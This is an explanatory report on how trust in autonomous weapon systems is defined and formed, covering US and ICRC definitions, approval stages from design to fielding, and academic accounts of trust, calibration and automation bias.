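# Trust in autonomous weapon systems: what it means and how it forms from design to combat use

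## What is an autonomous weapon, and who has to trust it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, finds and attacks targets without further human approval. Some guns on warships work this way, shooting down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. So do certain drones that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. The person who activates such a weapon gives up the last decision about each shot and has to trust the weapon instead. Trust here means being willing to leave the job to the weapon, knowing that people may die if it fails. Most of the grounds for that trust come from the earlier work of engineers, testers and trainers whom the operator will probably never meet.

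### What counts as autonomous

Much of the public debate borrows its definition from the US Department of Defense. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to use force against it, and to select one is to identify it for attack. The definition depends mostly on selection. If an operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and the weapon only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the operator only sets it to look for a certain model of tank, because the weapon then selects the target itself.

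The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones could now hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

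The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by what triggers the attack. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, its sensor readings trigger the use of force based on a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. As a result, the user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2026). The technology can be crude and need not involve artificial intelligence (AI), so the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. The two definitions usually agree on drones and air-defence guns, but someone who claims that armies have used autonomous weapons for generations may be including mines.

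In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

Remotely operated weapons are different from autonomous weapons, although news reports often confuse the two. The pilot of a remotely operated drone controls it from elsewhere, chooses the target on a screen and strikes it. According to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and many of these drones fly under a pilot's direct control. The pilot has to trust the drone's radio link and steering, but doesn't have to trust it to choose a target.

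A decision-support tool is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but does not itself apply force. It might turn satellite pictures into a list of likely missile launchers, which an officer then accepts or rejects. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* treats such tools as a source of risk separate from autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues instead that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The paper has a point, because the selecting happens in the software. Still, an officer who can reject the list is a safeguard that an autonomous weapon lacks, at least if the officer really checks it.

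### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field often describe a weapon by where the human stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking it.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the American company's Altius drone has worked this way in the field, identifying a possible target and leaving the final decision to the operator. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles. With a human *out* of the loop, the weapon runs the whole attack unsupervised. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys radar transmitters. Under the Pentagon's definition,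 both the ship's gun and the Harpy are autonomous because they select their own targets, even though a person can stop the gun.

The same weapon can move between these positions. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, and the drone can reportedly fly an entire mission by itself. Its users have limited its autonomy through procedure, and those limits could be changed without changing any part of the drone.

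US policy does not require a human to stay "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive contained no such requirement and that Pentagon policy never used the phrase. The directive instead calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately loose because the right level depends on the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment entirely before launch, by choosing where and for how long the weapon may search.

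### One drone, from design to update

A hypothetical small drone finds and strikes military vehicles. A commander draws a five-kilometre square on a map and sets a forty-minute limit. The drone flies to the square, scans the ground with a camera, compares each object with a stored profile of armoured vehicles, and dives onto the first good match. "Armoured vehicle" is a class of target, not a group that an operator picked out, so the drone is autonomous under both definitions. It falls outside the directive's exemptions, which mainly cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Under the US rules, senior officials have to approve it twice.

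During *design*, the engineer decides which tasks the machine can do well enough to do alone. This includes judging whether the camera can tell a tank from a tractor at dusk, and how poor a match must be before the drone breaks off its attack. These decisions are based largely on laboratory results, and everyone who handles the drone later has to accept them. Three senior officials then decide whether formal development should begin: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense requires them to check, among other things, that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. They must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials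 have to trust a plan at this stage because no finished drone exists yet.

In *developmental testing*, a tester looks for faults in the drone and checks it against its design requirements. The tester has to decide how far to believe the results, since a high hit rate on a dry, empty range may mean little for a wet village street. The tester also decides whether the drone is sound enough to hand to soldiers for a trial.

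That trial is *operational testing*, in which typical users work with the drone under realistic conditions, ideally against someone playing an enemy who hides and jams. A drone with an excellent camera can still fail if soldiers draw the box in the wrong place or misread the status display. The operational tester therefore judges whether the drone and its crew can do the mission together.

In *training*, the operator begins to form their own view of what fools the drone, when it misses, and when to call it back. They also have to decide whether the drone behaves as the instructors say it does. The military service must certify that its operators have learned enough about the system to use it with proper judgment and within the law.

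*Fielding* means issuing the drone to units for use in operations, and it needs the second approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review the drone again, now with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They consider test results, a completed legal review and evidence about training. The Pentagon's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still doing the mission, and it explicitly rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. So the officials can approve a drone that sometimes errs, and they decide how much error to accept on behalf of people who have no part in the decision. If the military need is urgent, they can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

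Once the drone is approved, the commander still has to decide whether to use it on a given day, weighing this box, this weather and these villages against what the tests covered. The operator decides whether to launch and, if the link holds, whether to let the attack continue. Troops nearby decide only whether to drive their own vehicles close to the box, relying on the drone to tell them from the enemy. US Patriot air-defence batteries made this kind of error in 2003, when they shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq. Civilians inside the box could also be mistaken for the enemy, but they have no say in any of these decisions.

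An allied government decides whether the drone may fly from its bases or over its territory, and whether its soldiers should fight beside it. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that the United States could lose basing or overflight rights after an incident, which would give an adversary a motive to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Citizens decide through elections and their representatives whether their armed forces should have such a drone, though they have little information. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through its review.

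The weapon may then need *updating*. Suppose the enemy welds metal cages onto its tanks and the drone stops recognising them, so engineers give it a new target profile. All earlier judgments were about a slightly different weapon. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially, the senior officials have to review the approved weapon again, while smaller changes go through further testing. The engineer has to decide whether the new profile has broken something else, and the operator has to decide whether last year's experience still applies.

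All this depends on somebody watching the weapon after it enters service, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress, of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but officials who do not know whether monitoring will happen are unlikely to be planning for it.

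### Where such weapons stand in late 2026

The US Navy has had Phalanx, an autonomous radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since about 1980. The ICRC finds that militaries still generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Drones are making those limits harder to keep, because a drone that needs a radio link is of little use once the enemy jams it. According to Just Security, operators chose the targets on their screens for the Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, but the drones could carry on after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, also selects its own targets, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive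 weapon of this kind, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

American policy is moving towards looser control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine foresees a change in the future. In his June memorandum, President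 Trump ordered faster adoption of AI but required that it be reliable and controllable.

Suppliers have become part of the dispute. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Internationally, the ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The United Nations had hoped for one by 2026, but governments still disagree even about how to define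 an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to get autonomous weapons to troops faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. For now, a single task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This should shorten the path from trial to use, but it also means that the people who judge whether a weapon is ready work for the organisation responsible for deploying it.

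## What does it mean to trust a weapon?

The people who have to trust an autonomous weapon can mean different things by trust. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that the academic literature contains more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. Many differ only in wording, but others differ on whether a person can trust a machine at all. That question matters to an army that wants its soldiers to fight beside autonomous weapons.

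A single case makes the definitions easier to compare. A soldier has to cross an open street to reach a house from which someone has been shooting. A tracked robot with a machine gun stands behind her, watching the windows and firing at anyone it identifies as a gunman. Nobody approves each burst, because a gunman may show himself for only a second. A family may be sheltering on the ground floor. The crossing takes about fifteen seconds, and the soldier has her back to the gun the whole way.

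### Goals, risk and power

In 2004 the researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Much later work on automation has adopted this definition. It fits the soldier on the street, whose goal is to reach the house alive. She cannot be sure what the robot will do when a face appears at a window, and she is in the open. If she were watching from inside an armoured vehicle, she might still think the robot a good shot, but she would not be trusting it with anything.

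Trusting a robot is different from relying on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. If the soldier's sergeant orders her to cross the street, she will probably go even if she doesn't expect the robot to protect her. She then relies on the robot without trusting it. Some definitions blur this distinction. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites one, still common in robotics, that treats trust as a kind of reliance, in which you rely on others who have influence over you not to harm you. By that definition, the soldier seems to trust the robot as soon as she steps off the kerb, and an officer who measured trust by counting crossings could mistake obedience for trust.

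Yosef Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that serves the Pentagon, and Kristen Alexander works at the Pentagon's office for operational testing. They define trust as a state in which a person gives someone or something else power over some of their goals, believing they could not have achieved those goals better on their own. They doubt that any definition will satisfy everyone. Under theirs, trusting a weapon means giving it power over only part of what one cares about. For example, a soldier might leave the windows to a robot but still decide when to run.

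The definition fits her awkwardly, though. Her commander gave the robot this power by sending it with the squad, and the commander can take it back, while she can only refuse an order. The definition also compares the robot with doing the job alone, and even a mediocre robot would pass that test because she cannot run and shoot at the windows at the same time. She would like to know whether it is better than a human machine-gunner. Razin and Alexander's definition describes the commander's position well, but Lee and See's comes closer to hers.

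### What the soldier expects of the robot

Razin and Alexander find that researchers increasingly sort trust by what the trusting person expects. The first expectation is *competence*: the robot can hit a gunman at a window and will not hit her. The second is *adherence to norms*, meaning the laws, morals and rules she shares. She expects the robot to hold its fire if the gunman drops his rifle and raises his hands, or if the figure at the window is a child. The third is *support for one's aims*. She expects the robot to be there to get her across, not to pursue another goal that happens to match hers for the moment.

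A robot can fail the last expectation while meeting the other two, odd as that expectation sounds for a machine. Suppose its software ranks targets by military value, and halfway through her crossing it turns to engage a mortar team at the far end of the street. It shoots accurately and breaks no law, but she loses her cover. Razin and Alexander point out that any understanding of the mission a machine shares with its user belongs as much to its makers. Whether the robot is on her side therefore depends largely on what its engineers programmed it to prioritize and what her commander set it to do.

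Military research often uses a narrower idea of trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks, which is mostly competence. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood thinks such accounts leave too much out. He draws on surveys of ordinary usage by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that words for trust fall into two groups, "performance trust" (reliable, capable) and "moral trust" (sincere, ethical). People mostly apply the first group to machines, but Wood argues that weapons need both and that the two can conflict. For example, a weapon that holds fire when civilians are close will strike less reliably, but may deserve more moral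 trust for that reason.

Wood also argues that whether people should trust a drone can depend on the mission. An army unit fighting a conventional enemy might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find useless and alarming. The soldier and the family also need different things from the robot during the fifteen-second crossing. If it stops firing whenever a second figure appears beside the gunman, the soldier has worse cover but the family has a better chance of surviving. Some failures are bad for everybody, and a robot that shoots the soldier it is covering is untrustworthy under any account of trust.

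### Why more autonomy could mean less trust

As robots become more capable, soldiers may find them harder to trust. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the kind of trust that a truly autonomous weapon requires. Heather Roff works on the ethics of war and David Danks is a philosopher and psychologist. Their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, lay out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

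1. Trust can rest on prediction. A soldier trusts her rifle because she knows *what* it will do. Roff and Danks call this "thin" trust, and it holds only in conditions that she already knows.
2. Trust can also rest on understanding *why* someone acts: their values, beliefs and dispositions. This "thick" trust carries over to situations that neither person has met before.
3. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. They need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover everything that might happen.
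4. A weapon that plans or learns can do new things even in familiar conditions, so soldiers cannot predict it well enough for thin trust.
5. Such a weapon has no human beliefs, desires or reasons. Soldiers are unlikely to know what it has in their place, so they cannot give it thick trust either.

An autonomous weapon is somewhere between a tool and a comrade. At least in the near future, the more autonomous it becomes, the less soldiers can trust it.

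If the robot on the street can only fire at muzzle flashes inside an arc that an engineer has marked out, the soldier can watch it on a range for a week, learn how it behaves and stay out of the arc. If it can also plan, it might leave its position while she is crossing and roll round the corner towards the back of the house. The move may be clever. If a friend with a machine gun had done the same, she would assume that he had seen something and that he would not leave her exposed without a good reason. She has no such basis for guessing why the robot moved.

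Roff and Danks's argument covers fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. It concerns weapons that do more than the Pentagon's definition requires, because they also recognise changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate goal. Roff and Danks described such weapons as probably near-future. Thin trust might be enough for the Phalanx naval gun, which does one job in one kind of place. It may also be enough for a drone that hunts armoured vehicles inside a marked square, as long as the square resembles the places where testers tried it.

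To trust a weapon, a soldier needs to predict some of its behaviour, but not all of it. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He would not know in advance how it would move through the room, or necessarily what it would consider hostile. A soldier does not need to know the robot's route, just as the owner of a strong chess program can expect it to beat him without being able to predict its moves. But she does need to know whom the robot will treat as hostile, because that could include her.

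Thin trust can therefore survive a lot of unpredictability if the important things stay predictable. An engineer could, for instance, fit a mechanical stop that keeps the gun from pointing at the strip of street where she is running. But a stop only prevents mistakes that somebody foresaw, and Danks is worried about unforeseen ones. He says it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation without understanding what it prioritises. That seems right, and the chess example doesn't address this problem, because the rules of chess do not change during a game.

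### Handlers and dogs

Roff and Danks propose three remedies and suspect that armies may need all of them. The unit could have a specialist *handler* for the weapon, as it might for a military dog. The whole unit could train with the weapon, from boot camp onwards or on low-stakes missions. And armies could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

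With a handler in the squad, the soldier needs to trust the handler, whom she knows, to tell her when to run. She no longer has to understand the robot herself. This helps her a great deal, but the handler still has to know when it is safe to run in front of the robot.

Wood thinks that a handler can know this without seeing inside the machine. People trust dogs without being able to see into their minds, and an owner often trusts a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about dog behavior. The owner is familiar with the pet and can sense when something is wrong, and Wood says that pilots and tank commanders develop the same sense for their machines. Training also matters. A gun dog and a guide dog will both fetch a ball, but the gun dog runs straight after it while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. Wood prefers the dog to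 two other comparisons in the literature. In Wood's view, comparing the weapon to a child soldier suggests more unpredictability than any army should accept, and calling it a "centaur", a fusion of human and machine, obscures the fact that the machine can act when nobody is directing it.

Wood concludes that trust does not require transparency, and adds that humans are opaque too. If an opaque weapon worked as intended under a huge range of test conditions and held back whenever the target was unclear, people could reasonably call it capable, reliable and even, somewhat awkwardly, ethical.

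This is a good answer to anyone who insists on reading the robot's code before trusting it, but a weaker one to Roff and Danks, who asked for an understanding of the weapon's values and dispositions rather than its mechanism. The soldier cannot see into her friend's brain, but she knows that he is afraid of dying and would be ashamed to abandon her, because she feels the same way. Long familiarity with a robot might replace some of this understanding, but it might also make a handler confident and wrong. Wood concedes in a note that familiarity does not automatically make an animal's behaviour predictable, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Unlike a dog's behaviour, a robot's can also change overnight because of a software update.

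The British Ministry of Defence has taken up a milder version of the argument. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with the ministry's research laboratory, summarises Roff and Danks's remedies as better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation, and matches each to the ministry's November 2024 rules on dependable AI. The card leaves out the handler, perhaps because it is easier to require evaluation than to give a squad several months with a robot.

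### Trust without a mind

One way around this problem is to define trust without requiring the trusted system to have values or reasons. Balis and O'Neill (2022) do this for AI in military command generally, not only for weapons, in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In their account, a person trusts an AI system when they have positive expectations of its behaviour, and they need not attribute intention or morality to it.

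Balis and O'Neill follow everyday usage, in which people say that they trust their car. They know that purists will object, because traditional accounts of trust include a belief in the other party's goodwill and the risk that the other party will betray you. Today's AI has no goodwill, so a purist would speak only of confidence or reliability. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers still disagree. Some say that nobody can trust an AI system because it has no emotions or because nobody can hold it responsible, while others have adapted theories of trust to include AI.

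The street example partly supports the purists. Suppose the covering fire stops and the soldier is wounded. If a human gunner had stopped out of spite, her friends would say that he had betrayed her. It would make little sense for them to say this about the robot, but they might say it about an officer who knew its gun tended to jam and sent it anyway. So the RUSI account can leave betrayal out of the soldier's relation to the robot, provided that it includes betrayal in her relation to the people who sent it. Balis and O'Neill partly do this. They expect that with more mature AI the trusted party will usually include the system's provider as well as the system, and they consider trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest kind to achieve.

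Their account explains when the word "trust" applies, so it does not refute Roff and Danks, who ask when a soldier's trust is justified. A soldier can have positive expectations of a robot for excellent reasons or for none.

Sending robots to war is attractive mainly because it risks no lives on the side that sends them. Another objection, from Simpson (2011) in *Robots, trust and war*, is that this also makes robots peculiarly hard to trust. He was writing about counter-insurgency, where an army has to win over the local population. The family on the ground floor might believe that a young soldier who has put himself in danger is serious about protecting them, but doubt that a machine is. However, they have little evidence about the soldier's character either. If they trust him at all, it may be because his army has rules and punishes soldiers who break them. They could trust a robot in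 this limited way if it dependably held its fire.

Lawyers tend to avoid the word "trust". McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that people who develop AI usually describe the relationship between humans and AI in terms of trust, while lawyers discuss how humans can keep control. On the street, an officer with a stop switch has some control over the robot, so he needs to trust it less than the soldier, who has no switch and must rely on trust.

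### Tate's case against "built-in trust"

David Tate, also of the Institute for Defense Analyses, would like officials to use the word "trust" much less. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) argues that the word covers several unrelated needs, and that using it for all of them makes people look for one solution. When officials say that testing should "build trust" in a weapon, they combine the needs of several groups. The commander needs enough evidence to authorise its use. The operator needs to rely on it when it works and not when it doesn't, which depends on training and the design of the controls as well as on tests. Congress needs a reason to pay for it, and the public wants to believe that it serves national security within ethical limits.

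Evidence that satisfies one of these groups may be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service after its long grounding, the airline announced that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. No safety regulator would care about this, but Tate thinks passengers reasonably might if they had no other way to judge the aircraft.

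In place of a general demand for trust, Tate defines a property of the system, its trustworthiness, by three criteria. On the street they come to this:

- **Used correctly, the system dependably does its job well.** The robot keeps gunmen away from the windows while the soldier crosses.
- **Used correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.** It does not shoot her, the family or a man who is surrendering.
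- **The people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.** A tired squad at three in the morning will point it at the right house and notice when it has stopped working.

Engineers are most likely to forget the third criterion. Tate's example is a self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to take over after hours of boredom. The car may do everything its designers intended and still not be trustworthy, because people are very bad at watching a task they have no part in. He also cites software for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. But a 2015 study of its use in ordinary clinics found higher costs and no improvement in detection.

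Tate's sharpest criticism is of the idea that developers can "build in" trust. Trust is a state of mind in other people, who need different facts to reach it, so developers can't build it in the way a watchmaker builds accuracy into a watch. Tate says no known method lets designers produce the right amount of trust in advance in everyone who needs it. In many cases, they will have to find what works by trial and error with customers and users, sometimes changing how the weapon is used as well as how it is made.

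Tate quotes Konaev and her colleagues as an example of the language he dislikes, which is a little unfair. They do describe how defence researchers try to "build trust into the system", and they defend part of the effort. A soldier in a convoy with driverless trucks needs to know what a truck will do when it meets an obstacle, and she can get that information from the truck only if someone designed it to provide it. But Konaev and colleagues call such features necessary but not sufficient, and they cite an earlier report's view that trust is not an innate trait of the system. A companion article, CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, warns that trust "built in" for one team may not carry over to new members or different missions. Galliott (2018), in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, likewise treats engineering as only one part of the problem. So they disagree with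 Tate less than his tone suggests, although military research has been slow to reflect this shared view. CSET found the word "trust" in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 Pentagon research efforts on autonomy, and 11 of 287 on AI.

Tate recommends that officials aim for *assurance*. A system is assured when the authority responsible for it has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified conditions. Someone therefore has to specify the audience, the claim, the evidence and the level of confidence required. For the robot, a claim might be that in daylight, on streets shorter than 200 metres, it will almost never fire at a soldier wearing a particular marker. The structured argument that supports such claims is called an assurance case.

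Assurance partly answers Roff and Danks's point that prediction fails in new situations, because it permits the weapon only in situations where somebody has evidence of how it behaves. This may confine the weapon to a small part of what it can do. Tate accepts that restriction as the alternative to fielding weapons of unknown trustworthiness, and in 2021 he thought it was often easier to build an autonomous weapon than to know how far it deserved trust. His remedy works less well once the fighting moves outside the permitted conditions, for example when smoke fills the street and the markers disappear, because someone then has to notice that the assurance no longer applies.

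Assurance cannot replace trust for the soldier either. She will never read the assurance case, and she has a few seconds to decide whether to run. She may freeze in the doorway because she distrusts a good robot, or run when she should have waited because she trusts a bad one. Either way the squad uses the robot badly, and it fails Tate's third criterion. Tate acknowledges that the operator's personal trust comes closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, and that the performance of human and machine together often depends on it. His proposal is best read as advice to officials to stop saying "trust" when they mean that they have seen enough evidence to sign.

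### The politics of the word

All these accounts assume that the robot will be deployed. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) objects to that assumption. It draws on American, British and Australian defence documents to argue that official talk of trust helps to get autonomous weapons built and accepted. It says officials ask how to make the weapons trustworthy but neglect the political questions of whom they will attack and for what purpose. The argument extends the work of Maja Zehfuss, who holds that talk of ethics has legitimised war and even made it more violent.

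In its strategy for responsible AI, the Pentagon values trust because it "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. The British defence AI strategy aims to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" the legitimate development of AI. The Royal Australian Navy states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", although it cannot know beforehand whether they will deserve trust. American advisers to the navy expected adversaries to accept less trust in their own systems, which presents the United States as the more careful side before anyone has compared the weapons.

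The Pentagon's language shows the same habit. According to Mezzacappa et al. (2025), one tenet of its strategy is to "ensure warfighter trust" through education, training and testing. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2021 that operators, commanders and the American people all "must come to trust" different aspects of military AI. Neither phrase leaves much room for a soldier who examines a robot carefully and correctly decides not to trust it. In the civilian debate, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone further, calling "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and a tool for ethics washing, the use of ethical language to make an activity look more responsible than it is.

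The evidence for the political critique has limits. The article concentrates on documents that feature trust prominently, so it cannot show how dominant this language is in defence policy as a whole. By its own account, it also does not trace how the language has affected military decisions or how readers have received it. The article establishes a pattern in official writing, but it is still unknown whether that pattern has led to any weapon being built that otherwise would not have been.

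People who want to keep the word "trust" can point out that the same literature also warns against too much of it. The article notes that American documents give substantial attention to matching trust to what a system can do. Razin and Alexander say outright that designers should not always try to maximise trust, and that vendors have an interest in maximising it that testers should not share. A tester who takes this seriously can use the language of trust to stop a weapon. Even if officials never used the word again, the soldier whose government sends the robot would still need to know whether to run in front of it, whatever she thinks of the war.

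This answers the charge that talk of trust must favour the weapon, but part of the critique still holds. Tate's criteria cover whether a system does what someone intends, but not whether the intention is justified. A robot could meet all three in a raid that should never have taken place, and its competence would give the family on the ground floor no reason to feel reassured. Wood's peacekeepers show that a judgement about trust can take the mission into account, but only if someone raises the issue. Legislatures and governments negotiating a treaty have the authority to do so, which a tester at a firing range lacks, and they still need to consider the mission when a weapon tests well.

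## How much trust is the right amount?

Soldiers should trust a weapon as much as its reliability justifies. People may die if soldiers trust it too much and fail to check it, but too little trust means giving up protection they could have had. A weapon's reliability changes with the place, the weather and the enemy, and people often fail to notice.

### Matching trust to the weapon

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See plot a person's trust against a machine's capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, which they call calibrated trust. Above the diagonal, people over-trust the machine and tend to use it where it will fail. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the diagonal, people under-trust the machine and miss out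 on its help, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability but be too low in some conditions and too high in others. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in sunshine and 55% of the time in rain. An operator who always treats it as 75% reliable will check it more than she needs to in sunshine and believe it too readily in rain. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning that large changes in what the drone can do make little difference to how much she trusts it.

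They also ask how *specific* trust is. A drone may fly to the right place every time and still mistake tractors for tanks. If the operator trusts its navigation but not its ability to identify targets, her trust has high functional specificity. If her trust drops while smoke covers the road and returns when the smoke clears, her trust has high temporal specificity.

People can sometimes trust each of a machine's functions separately. In experiments on industrial process control, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Razin and Alexander, however, warn of "contagion", in which one failure lowers trust in unrelated parts of a system. The difference may be due to the information operators receive, which Lee and See say partly determines how specific their trust is to each part. A plant operator can often see which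 pump has failed, but a soldier who sees a drone hit the wrong truck cannot tell whether the camera, the map or the software was at fault.

Trust can also match capability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that research on automation treats trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A soldier who fully trusts everything the army issues will be right about a good weapon, but she will keep trusting it after a bad software update. The paper adds that researchers typically test calibration by varying a tool's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it, although soldiers under orders may rely on a weapon they do not trust.

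A machine's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it only if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard questions about science, logic and probability with an AI chatbot that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

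The percentages may not carry over to weapons, because a targeting system, unlike a chatbot, usually doesn't produce arguments for its answers. Operators probably still need feedback to judge how much to trust a system, but in war they often don't get it. For example, an operator whose drone destroys a vehicle behind a hill may never learn who was inside.

Even well-adjusted trust does not guarantee good decisions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an experiment that found no evidence that people performed better or caught more of an aid's failures if they adjusted their trust as its reliability changed. One likely reason is that someone who knows a machine is wrong one time in ten still can't tell when it is wrong.

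### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person acts on wrong output, as the Patriot crews did in 2003 when they fired on friendly aircraft. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an operator watching a drone's video might overlook a school bus beside the target because the software has not marked it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" only for the response to wrong advice and treat the response to missing advice as complacency.

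Expertise offers limited protection against automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

Workload strongly affects how well people catch an automated system's failures. Lee and See describe experiments in which people caught almost all of the failures when watching the system was their only task, but fewer when they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Lee and See suggest that trust may reinforce itself, because a person who trusts the machine watches it less, sees fewer of its faults and so trusts it more.

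They also give a more charitable explanation, which is that attention is limited, and someone with several jobs may do best by checking a reliable machine only now and then. That person will miss some failures without being biased. If so, an army that asks one operator to supervise six drones has accepted that he will miss some errors, however well it trains him.

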